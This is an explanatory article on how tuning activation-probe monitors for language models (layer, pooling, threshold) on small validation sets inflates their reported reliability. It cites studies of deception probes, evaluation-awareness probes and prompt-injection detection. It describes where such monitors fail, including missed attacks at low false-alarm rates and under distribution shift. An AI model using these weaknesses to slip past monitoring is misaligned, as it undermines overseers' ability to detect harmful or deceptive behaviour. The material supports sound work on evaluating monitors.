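# Overfitting to the validation set when selecting layers, neurons and thresholds for monitors

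## What is tuned in a monitor, and on which data

An activation monitor reads a language model's internal activity and raises an alarm when that activity resembles what the model computes on harmful material. Developers build these monitors to detect requests for help with a cyberattack, deceptive answers, or an AI agent that is about to obey instructions planted by an attacker. The monitors need little extra computation because they use numbers the model already computes in order to reply. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimated that theirs needed about a million times less computation than a mid-sized language model doing the same job. By January 2026, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed systems that screen traffic with a low-compute monitor before running a more compute-intensive classifier, according to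 *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026).

Building a monitor involves many small choices. Developers usually make them by trying the alternatives on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples not used in training, and keeping whichever scores best. Overfitting to the validation set happens when the chosen option scores well partly because of chance features of those particular examples. The score then overstates how well the monitor will do on other examples, even ones of the same kind.

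### From prompt to alarm

Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through 80 layers. Each layer outputs a vector of 8,192 numbers, called activations, for every token. Papers on probing often use "neuron" to mean one position in this vector, although strictly a neuron is a unit inside one of the layer's sub-networks. A "feature" is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a recognisable property of the text. A prompt of 100 tokens produces about 65 million activations (80 × 100 × 8,192), which the monitor has to reduce to a single decision.

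Most monitors use only one of the model's layers. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a model's output could have serious consequences. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, then gives each token a score. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each neuron's activation by its own weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score high and benign ones low. A probe with 8,192 weights can fit a few thousand training examples almost perfectly without capturing anything general, so developers add a penalty on large weights and have to choose its strength.

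Pooling then combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with probe weights 2 and −1, and a prompt had three tokens with activations (0.1, 0.3), (1.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.1). The token scores are −0.1, 2.0 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.73, their maximum is 2.0, and the last token's score is 0.3. With the same model, probe and prompt, a monitor that raises an alarm above 1.0 would do so only under max pooling. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over a sliding window of tokens, and two weighted averages.

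The threshold is set last. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that an operator deploys a score, an aggregation rule and a threshold together, and that a good probe score is evidence about only part of what is deployed. A configuration is one complete setting of the pipeline (layer, neurons or features, weights, pooling, random seed and threshold).

### Error rates and AUROC

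Suppose a monitor scores four harmful prompts at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five benign prompts at 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.55, it flags three of the four harmful prompts, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five benign prompts, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false positive but lowers the true positive rate to 25%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the monitor ranks examples before anyone has picked a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random benign one, with ties counted as half:

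AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the harmful example and S⁻ that of the benign one. The nine prompts above form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt. The harmful prompt has the higher score in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which no operator would use, so it is a poor guide to performance when false alarms must be rare. McKenzie and colleagues' probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on datasets unlike their training data, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%. Both measures were high in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), where a deception probe had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95–99% of deceptive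 responses at a threshold set for 1% false positives on ordinary chat. A developer who selects by AUROC and then deploys at 1% false positives has tuned a different measure from the one that matters in deployment.

### Counting the configurations

With 80 layers, five penalty strengths and four pooling rules, a developer has 80 × 5 × 4 = 1,600 configurations, or 16,000 with ten random seeds for each. The seed hardly matters for a penalised linear probe, whose training problem has a single best solution, but probes with attention or hidden layers can reach different solutions with different seeds. Thresholds multiply the number again, since 300 validation examples with distinct scores allow 301 thresholds that flag different sets of examples. Developers can't search exhaustively over individual neurons, because there are nearly 4 × 10³² ways to pick ten out of 8,192, so they rank the neurons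 by some score and keep the top few. The raw count of configurations exaggerates the number of separate chances for a good score by luck, because many configurations are near-copies of one another, such as two probes on adjacent layers.

Published searches are of similar size. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for signs that a model can tell a test from real use. They trained 480 probes, one for each combination of 80 layers and six datasets. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, searched over layers, four pooling rules and three penalty strengths. A full sweep of these options on a 32-layer model has 384 configurations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, fixed the layer in advance, halfway through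 Google's model, but trained each probe design from 100 seeds and used an automated search to try about 2,500 further designs.

The datasets used to compare configurations are often small. McKenzie and colleagues compared pooling rules on development sets of 274 to 1,028 examples each, half of them high-stakes. If a set contains 100 harmful examples and a monitor catches 80 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true positive rate extends about eight percentage points either way, and the rates of dozens of competing configurations may fall within that interval.

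Harmful examples can be very scarce, because well-trained models seldom misbehave. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) used probes to find the layer at which an upcoming harmful tool call is easiest to predict. They collected 2,560 responses per model to choose this layer, but for Qwen3.5-9B only two responses were harmful, both from the same family of scenarios. They compared layers by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on harmful and on benign cases, so getting one more harmful case right or wrong changes the score by 25 points. Bonás and colleagues note that this limits the reliability of the result.

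Benign examples can be scarce too. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), a study of harmful instructions to robots, set each threshold for a 1% false positive rate using only 40 to 47 benign examples. With so few, the highest-scoring benign example effectively determined the threshold.

### Training, validation, calibration and test data

Developers fit the probe's weights on training data and choose between configurations on validation data. They compute the alarm threshold from calibration data, which usually contain only benign examples because the false positive rate depends only on those. They use test data only to score the finished monitor and report the result. If they act on a poor test result, for example by switching to another layer and testing again, the test set becomes a second validation set.

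Bonás and colleagues divided their 108 scenarios into separate sets: 35 for fitting, 16 for choosing the layer, 17 for choosing the strength of an intervention on the model's activations, and 40 for the final test. They also kept related requests, along with all translations and repeated answers, in the same set. Otherwise, near-copies of training examples can end up in the test set, and a monitor can score well by memorizing them. Wiryadi grouped code by project for the same reason.

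Many studies use cross-validation instead of a separate validation set. In the five-fold version, the developer splits the training data into five parts, trains on four and scores on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for scoring. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) chose the layer and penalty of their linear probe this way in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. A choice made on training data cannot bias the evaluation sets, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out in explaining a similar procedure. However, the winner's cross-validation score is still too high, because it won the comparison partly by luck.

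Nguyen and colleagues used the same dataset to pick the best layer for each of their six probes, set the alarm threshold, and report the headline AUROCs, which ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. They had also trained some of the probes on material from that dataset. They were aware of the risk and computed their metrics both with and without the dataset. As a further check, they applied the same threshold to other datasets.

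Even when validation and test examples are strictly separated, the validation data may not resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. Kramár and colleagues shared no prompts between their splits. Their test measured nine kinds of error, including false alarms on very long prompts and missed jailbreaks (prompts rewritten to slip past a model's safeguards). The validation data covered only two of the nine, with 8,283 short benign prompts and 483 short attacks, so they had to choose seeds and thresholds without evidence on the other seven.

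### Selection optimism, shift loss and selection regret

Write c for a configuration and c* for the one the developer chose. Let V̂(c) be its score on the validation set at hand, V(c) its expected score on fresh data from the same distribution, and D(c) its expected score on deployment data. If the developer reports the validation score, the gap between reported and deployed performance is

V̂(c*) − D(c*) = [V̂(c*) − V(c*)] + [V(c*) − D(c*)]

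The left bracket is the selection optimism, and the right bracket is the shift loss. Selection optimism arises even when deployment and validation data have the same distribution, and it shrinks as the validation set grows. Shift loss would remain even with an infinite validation set. A clean test set drawn from the validation distribution removes the optimism from the reported figure but does not reveal the shift loss.

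The decomposition follows one from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks and found that classifiers scored lower on them. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap, caused by years of tuning on the old test set; a distribution gap, caused by differences between the old and new images; and a generalization gap, caused by random sampling of the new test set. The adaptivity gap corresponds to selection optimism and the distribution gap to shift loss. The generalization gap has no counterpart in the equation above because V and D are expected scores. Recht and colleagues also pointed out that a single classifier's old and new scores are not enough to determine how much each gap contributed to the drop. Separating the gaps requires either a third score, on fresh data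 from the old distribution, or a comparison across many classifiers.

Selection regret answers a separate question, namely whether the developer picked the wrong candidate:

selection regret = max over c of D(c) − D(c*)

It is the best deployment score any candidate could have reached, minus the deployment score of the one chosen. Three monitors with invented AUROCs show how the quantities differ.

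| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Expected score, fresh data of the same kind | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Expected score, deployment data | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Best deployment score among the candidates | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Selection optimism | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Shift loss | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Selection regret | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

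All three monitors have the same reported score. The search inflated Monitor B's score, which a clean test set would have revealed, but the developer still chose nearly the best candidate available. Monitor A would do well on the same test set, scoring 0.94, but then lose 16 points in deployment. The best of the other candidates would have done only 0.01 better there, so a substantial improvement would require different training data or a different design. Monitor C has the same optimism and shift loss as A, but one of the rejected candidates would have reached 0.90 in deployment. Validation data closer to deployment might have led the developer to select it.

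Real measurements are harder to interpret. Wiryadi trained probes on five models to tell vulnerable code from its repaired version, and the selected configurations had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.85. On 152 held-out examples from other projects, the AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.771 for one model and from 0.846 to 0.787 for another, dropped slightly for a third, and rose slightly for the other two. An AUROC near 0.8 on 152 examples has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the two large drops could reflect some optimism from selection, some effect of the change of projects, and a good deal of chance.

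Researchers can measure regret when they score every candidate on deployment-like data, as Kramár and colleagues did with 100 seeds. For one probe design, the seed chosen on validation data had a test loss (a weighted error rate, where lower is better) of 0.025, while the best seed had 0.019. The difference of 0.006 is somewhat larger than the true regret, because the best seed was picked by its test loss, which was low partly by luck.

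Gao tested monitors on an agent that attackers tried to hijack through planted instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a successful attack. Two others had thresholds set for 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. Gao had fixed every layer, pooling rule and threshold before seeing the test data. Gao calculated that a rate as high as 18.7% would have a probability below 0.002 if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, which suggests that the distribution had shifted.

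If a service receives a million benign prompts a day, a false positive rate of 2% instead of the promised 1% produces 10,000 extra false alarms daily, and reviewers will notice within hours. Nobody labels unflagged traffic, so when a harmful prompt scores below the threshold, the operator may learn of it only after it has caused damage.

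## Why the best of many candidates looks better than it is

Selection optimism arises whenever someone takes the highest of several imperfect measurements at face value, even if the developer has made no mistake. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. In an extreme case, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, trained up to 15,160 models to predict each of 484 facts about teenagers and their families. They evaluated each winning procedure on data that had not been used to choose it, because its winning score would have been too high.

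The simplest case to analyse is a list of candidates that the developer fixes before seeing any scores. Searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next can overfit faster.

### The largest of several errors

Each candidate's validation score is its true score plus an error:

V̂(c) = V(c) + ε(c)

The error ε(c) comes from which examples ended up in the validation set. It averages zero for a candidate named in advance but more than zero for the winner, because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to win. If ten candidates have the same true score, the one with the largest error wins, and that error is the selection optimism.

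Suppose the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected value of the largest is then 0.56σ for two candidates, 1.54σ for ten and 2.43σ for 80. There is no simple exact formula for k candidates, but there is a simple upper bound:

E[max ε] ≤ σ √(2 ln k)

To derive the bound, let M be the largest of the k errors ε(c), and let t be any positive number. Then exp(tM) is one of the k values exp(tε(c)), so it is at most their sum. Each value has expectation exp(t²σ²/2), so E[exp(tM)] ≤ k exp(t²σ²/2). Jensen's inequality gives exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln k)/t + tσ²/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln k). The derivation doesn't assume that the errors are independent, so the bound also holds when they are correlated.

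Because of the logarithm, the expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 80 candidates to 1,600 raises it by about 39%. The size of the validation set matters more. Because σ is proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples, quadrupling that number halves the optimism.

A related bound covers all the candidates at once and does not assume normal errors. Hoeffding's inequality states that an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 misses its expectation by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). With k candidates, the probability that at least one misses by that much is at most k times as large (the union bound). So with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score lies within

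ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. Take the true positive rate on 100 harmful examples, with each candidate's threshold fixed in advance. At 95% confidence, the guarantee is ±0.14 for one candidate and ±0.20 for 80. Guaranteeing ±0.01 for all 80 would take about 40,000 harmful examples. These figures are pessimistic because the bound has to hold for the worst possible combination of candidates.

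### A sweep over 80 layers

Suppose a developer trains one probe on each of 80 layers and compares them on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. Every probe has a true AUROC of 0.90. James Hanley, a biostatistician, and Barbara McNeil, a physician, published a widely used approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A, measured on n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

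Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random positives both score above one random negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the probability that one random positive scores above two random negatives. Here Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so the standard error is about 0.023.

If the 80 errors were independent, the best layer's measured AUROC would be about 2.43 × 0.0226 ≈ 0.055 too high. The developer would report an AUROC of about 0.955 for a probe whose true AUROC is 0.90, and would probably believe that the chosen layer was better than the others.

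Errors on different layers are correlated, though. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so the activations at layer 41 are those at layer 40 plus a change. Probes on the two layers therefore receive much the same information. They also learn from the same training examples, and the developer scores them on the same validation prompts. If those prompts are easy, all the layers' scores rise together, which gives no layer an advantage.

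A simple model splits each error into a part that all the layers share and a part of its own:

ε(c) = σ [√ρ · Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) · Z(c)]

Z₀ and the Z(c) are independent standard normal variables, and ρ is the correlation between any two layers' errors. Only the Z(c) term affects which layer scores highest, so the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.95 this factor is 0.224, and the optimism falls from 0.055 to 0.012. Two independent candidates would produce about the same optimism, so the effective number of candidates in this sweep is roughly two.

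| Candidates | Expected largest error | Upper bound | Optimism, independent errors | Optimism, correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 0.035 | 0.008 |
| 80 | 2.43σ | 2.96σ | 0.055 | 0.012 |
| 1,600 | 3.37σ | 3.84σ | 0.076 | 0.017 |

The last row is approximate, since an AUROC cannot exceed 1 and its errors stop being normal as it gets close.

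The sampling error that the candidates share adds nothing to the expected optimism, but it remains in the reported score. At a correlation of 0.95, the shared error alone gives the winner's AUROC a standard error of about 0.022. In a single sweep, this error can easily be larger than the 0.012 that selection adds.

A correlation of 0.95 is also a strong assumption. If two classifiers are each right 85% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, one will be right and the other wrong on only about 3 of 200 examples. Adjacent layers may be that similar, but layers 10 and 70 probably aren't. If the 80 layers instead formed ten independent groups of near-identical neighbours, the optimism would be 0.035, the same as for ten independent candidates. The optimism in real sweeps is probably between 0.012 and 0.055, and lower if some layers are too much worse than the rest to have a real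 chance of being selected.

### An inflated report and a worse choice

Noise in validation scores inflates the winning candidate's reported score (selection optimism) and can lead the developer to choose a worse candidate (selection regret). When deployment data resemble the validation data, the optimism is on average at least as large as the regret. The winner's validation score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, whose score is correct on average. The winner's reported score therefore averages at least the best candidate's true score, so it exceeds the winner's own true score, on average, by at least the regret.

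Both harms depend on the gap between the candidates' true AUROCs. Consider two candidates with independent errors and a standard error of 0.0226 each. If their true AUROCs are equal, the winner looks 0.013 too good on average, but either choice is equally good. If they differ by 0.024, the developer picks the worse one 23% of the time. The average loss is then 0.005, the largest it can be for two such candidates, and the inflation is 0.010. If they differ by 0.10, the better one nearly always wins and both harms almost vanish. Correlation between the errors also reduces the loss. At a correlation of 0.95, the largest possible average loss is 0.001, because candidates scored on the same examples share most of their error, which cancels when they are compared.

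When the candidates are nearly tied and the developer quotes the winner's validation score, the main problem is that the reported score is too high. Testing the winner on a fresh test set corrects the reported score but doesn't change which candidate was chosen. A wrong choice can do substantial harm when a flexible search has little data to guide it.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, isolated the inflation by using data with nothing to learn. They studied classifiers that diagnose disease from gene activity, where samples are few and measurements many, much as in probing. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 features of pure noise. One type of classifier ignores genes that differ little between the classes, and they tuned how many it ignored with ten-fold cross-validation.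 The other was a support vector machine, and they tuned two of its settings with leave-one-out cross-validation. They then measured each tuned classifier's true error on 20,000 fresh samples.

Every setting necessarily had a true error of 50%, but the cross-validated error of the winning setting averaged 37.8% for the first classifier and 41.7% for the second. In more than a fifth of the datasets, this estimate was over 20 percentage points too low. Since every setting was equally useless, choosing the winner made the reported error misleading but did not make the classifier worse.

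Varma and Simon also explain why this happens in general. If k settings have the same true error, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to fall above or below it, the lowest estimate falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is 75% for two settings and 99.9% for ten. The biases they measured suggest that the effective number of settings was small. An error rate of 50% measured on 40 samples has a standard error of 7.9 points, so biases of 12.2 and 8.3 points correspond to roughly ten and four independent candidates. The biases were still large because estimates from only 40 samples are so noisy.

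Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured both harms. Their classifier predicts an example's class from its similarity to the training examples. Its settings determine how quickly similarity falls with distance and how heavily complex solutions are penalised. They first drew 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 examples each and tuned the settings step by step to reduce the cross-validated error. That error fell throughout, but the average error on fresh data fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise, as the tuning began to fit chance features of the sample.

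In a second experiment, they kept one training set of 256 examples and changed only the validation set. Across 100 validation sets of 64 examples each, the selected settings ranged from far too simple to far too complex. With 256 validation examples, the selected settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones, and fewer did badly on fresh data.

They also compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark datasets. The simple version has one distance setting for all the input features, while the flexible version has a separate setting for each. The flexible version matches the simple one when all its settings are equal, so with ideal tuning it could never do worse. In practice, the simple version had a significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version on only one. On a heart disease dataset with 13 features and 170 training examples, the flexible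 version scored better on the tuning criterion (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but had a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). A monitor with a separately tuned weight for every layer or feature group can overfit its tuning criterion in the same way.

The inflation was usually smaller. Cawley and Talbot tuned the simple version's two settings once on all the data and then cross-validated with those settings fixed, a common shortcut. They compared the result with a procedure that repeated the tuning inside each fold. The shortcut made the error rate look 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower across the 13 datasets. Many of these reductions are close to the typical difference between competing methods, so they could change which method appears to win.

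Inflation would not affect the choice if every candidate's score were too high by the same amount. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested how far this holds with 12 learning algorithms on 115 datasets. They chose an algorithm once by the inflated scores from tuning and once by nested cross-validation, which scores the whole tuning procedure on data it never used. The choices matched 62% of the time, or 71% when only the three strongest algorithms were candidates. When the choices differed, the difference in accuracy on fresh data was usually too small to matter. Always using the algorithm with the best average rank lost noticeably more accuracy, so choosing by validation score was worthwhile despite the inflation.

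The 12 algorithms each had one to three settings to tune, and Wainer and Cawley are less confident about comparisons between algorithms with very different numbers of settings. Even within that narrow range, gradient boosting, which had the most settings, ranked first by inflated score but third by nested cross-validation. A developer who tries 2,000 variants of an attention probe and five of a linear probe should expect the attention probe's best score to be more inflated.

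Cross-validation can also hide this inflation, because it trains each classifier on less data than the final one will have, which makes the scores slightly too low. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* (2014), a study of models that predict chemical properties from molecular structure, describes how the two biases can cancel at a particular fold size. That size depends on the data and the number of models compared, so a developer cannot rely on the biases cancelling. The study also notes that selection bias may be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models, which fits the calculation for neighbouring layers.

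### What heavily reused benchmarks show

If small searches can inflate scores, the most popular benchmarks in machine learning should be badly overfitted. Thousands of researchers tuned image classifiers on the same test images for about a decade. Recht and colleagues checked this directly by building new test sets, and accuracy on them was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

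The pattern of the drops is evidence against overfitting. Later classifiers had more chance to benefit from earlier test results, so overfitting should have made their gains shrink or vanish on new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set, and the order of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by selecting the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, which makes the drop mostly shift loss.

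This evidence is indirect, because the new images differ from the old ones. If harder images favoured the better classifiers, that could hide some overfitting. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) made a cleaner comparison in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, using 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictor. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the competition and their private scores only at the end. Since both parts normally come from the same distribution, a public score that is consistently higher than the private one indicates overfitting.

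The study found very little overfitting. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, with between 5,859 and 35,247 submissions each, public and private scores rose together. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the two scores differed by at most about one percentage point. In one of these competitions, the top submissions did slightly better on the private part, even though competitors had made 24,263 submissions against a public part of only 3,171 examples. Finer statistical tests found more small discrepancies among the top submissions than chance alone would produce, so there was some mild overfitting.

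Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had much larger gaps. In one, the public and private parts were not a proper random split. Three had only 90 to 209 examples in the public or private part, and in the fifth, about 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues excluded these five as unsuitable for measuring adaptive overfitting, and suggested 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to guard against it. The excluded cases are more relevant to anyone building a monitor, because their data look more like a monitor's validation set than the large competitions' data do.

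### Small and imbalanced validation sets

The size of the benchmarks largely explains why they held up. An accuracy of 76% measured on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Even with a million independent candidates, all fixed in advance, the best would look only about 0.9 points too good. Monitors don't have this protection. If a monitor catches 80% of 100 harmful examples, that rate has a standard error of four points, and the best of just ten independent candidates would look about six points too good.

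Similarity between candidates also reduces overfitting when selecting monitors, at least when the candidates are layers. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Without accounting for similarity, they calculated that a test set of 50,000 images could measure the accuracy of 257,397 classifiers, with 95% confidence that every measurement would be within one percentage point. Accounting for the observed similarity raised that number of classifiers about fourfold.

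At ImageNet accuracies, 85% agreement between two classifiers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. In the simple model above, that correlation reduces the optimism by only a little over a third. Probes on neighbouring layers are probably more alike than that, so the reduction is larger for them. A search that mixes distant layers, different feature sets and different probe designs will have less similar candidates, so the reduction will be smaller.

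Mania and colleagues also mention evidence that having many classes limits overfitting. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while a monitor usually has two. Having many classes can't be the whole explanation, though, because Roelofs and colleagues saw little sign of overfitting in the 40 competitions scored by AUROC, a measure for two-class problems. They lacked the data to put error bars on those scores.

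The stable rankings are less reassuring for a developer choosing between layers. The ImageNet classifiers ranged from about 21% to 83% in accuracy, so most of the gaps between them were far larger than the noise. Near the top, where the gaps were small, the order changed. The best classifier on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best, which had been only 0.4 points behind it, came first. Good layers in a sweep are often about that close. The developer may not find the best layer, but will usually lose little by picking another good one, as long as the deployment data resemble the validation data.

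When the classes are imbalanced, AUROC estimates are noisier than you would expect from the total number of examples. With ten harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the Hanley–McNeil standard error for a true AUROC of 0.90 is 0.065. That is nearly three times the standard error with 100 of each, even though the set is five times larger. The best of 80 layers would then look about 0.035 better than it is, even if the layers' errors were correlated at 0.95. Adding benign prompts hardly helps, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten harmful ones.

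Related examples reduce the validation set's effective size further, as in the Kaggle competition with seven people. If a developer writes 500 harmful prompts by rewording ten templates, a layer that happens to handle a few templates well scores better on dozens of prompts at once. The standard error then depends more on the number of templates than on the number of prompts, so formulas that assume independent examples will understate it.

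Some validation sets contain very few harmful responses. The one for Qwen3.5-9B in the study by Bonás and colleagues has only two. Suppose every layer detects half of such responses. Each layer then has a 25% chance of catching both, and the chance that at least one of ten independent layers does so is 94%. That layer would appear to have a perfect detection rate, although its true rate is 50%.

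## Choosing the layer

The layer is usually the easiest part of a monitor to search over. A model computes activations at every layer when it reads a prompt, so a developer needs only one pass over the labelled data to collect the activations for comparing all the layers. Researchers call this comparison a layer sweep.

### How a layer sweep works

The developer runs the model on each labelled prompt and saves every layer's activations, either at one position (often the last token of the prompt) or averaged over several tokens. The developer then rescales the activations, using means and standard deviations from the training examples only, and trains a separate probe on each layer with the same examples and settings. Scoring every probe on the same validation examples gives a curve of AUROC or accuracy against depth. The developer uses a selection rule to choose a layer from this curve, and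 the monitor then reads only that layer.

Some sweeps skip layers. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) probed 12 evenly spaced layers in each of 16 models. Its preliminary runs had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more candidate layers and so more chances of a lucky score. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tried only the last eight layers of a 36-layer model. A partial sweep like these may miss the model's best layer.

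### Selection rules in use

The simplest rule is to choose the layer with the highest validation score. Bonás and colleagues used this rule with balanced accuracy as the score and broke ties by choosing the lower layer. Counting layers from zero, they chose layer 18 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, layer 21 of 34 in Ministral-3-8B and layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Layers often tie when the validation task is easy, so some researchers take the earliest layer that reaches the maximum score. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did this with validation examples held out from each probe's training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* used the same rule with five-fold cross-validation on the training data. Its deception probes had cross-validated AUROCs of at least 0.996 on every layer from 11 to 20, and exactly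 1.000 on layers 12 and 13, so the rule selected layer 12.

The layer that cross-validation selects can depend on which score and which type of probe the developer compares. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 for their high-stakes monitor, 39% of the way through the model. *Probing and Steering*, a later study, used training examples from the same dataset and chose layer 20 of 32 in a smaller Llama model, 63% of the way through. The two studies used different selection criteria as well as different models. McKenzie and colleagues compared the accuracy of trained probes, while the later study compared the AUROC of difference-of-means probes, whose weights are the average activation on positive examples minus the average on negative ones. The later study then used the chosen layer for all five of its probe designs, and acknowledges that this mildly favours the difference-of-means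 design.

A developer with several datasets can look for one layer that works well on all of them. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise questions that a model cannot answer from the information given. For each model, they chose the layer with the highest average cross-validated AUROC across all the datasets.

Other studies pick the layer by its score on the same data they report, as Nguyen and colleagues did with their 480 evaluation-awareness probes. They had six training sets, and when they took the best probe from each, the four with the highest scores were all on layer 23 or 24. They took this as a sign that the model represents evaluation most distinctly in its earlier layers. Agreement across four training sets makes chance a less likely explanation, but they compared every probe on the same examples, so a quirk of those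 examples could have favoured the same two layers each time.

The control experiment doesn't show how much the probes benefited from layer selection. The preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816 on layer 23, while random directions on that layer scored 0.517 and a classifier that only counted special characters scored 0.598. But the probe's layer was chosen as the best of 80, whereas the random directions were tested only on that layer. A fairer control would score each random direction on its own best layer. The preferred probe would probably still have scored well above the random directions, but the weakest of the six selected probes scored only 0.642, and choosing the best of 80 layers could account for much of its lead over the character count.

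Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes to detect when an AI agent has just read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions. The hardest test set combined tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training. For each of eight models, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on that test set, with values from 0.934 to 0.979. They state that this choice of layer is descriptive, meant to characterise the strongest signal in each model.

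Chance errors on individual examples add little to these figures. The test set for one of the models, GLM-5.2, had 22,691 examples, about a quarter of them positive. If the examples were independent, the standard error of the model's AUROC of 0.949 would be about 0.002, and picking the best of 78 layers would add at most 0.005 to the AUROC. But the examples came from only 16 combinations of task suite, attack and instructions, so they are not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

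More importantly, a developer who has not seen the new attacks cannot know which layer will do best on them. The reported number estimates the best deployment score that any layer could have reached, which is the first term in the definition of selection regret. If the developer had to choose the layer in advance, the monitor could score lower. The peak was at layer 2 of 32 in one model and layer 38 of 78 in another, so a rule of thumb about depth would not have found it. Dong and colleagues suggest that anyone deploying such a probe sweep the layers on a small held-out calibration set. Their later experiments used the peak layers by default, so those results also assume a well-chosen layer.

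### How much a sweep inflates the score

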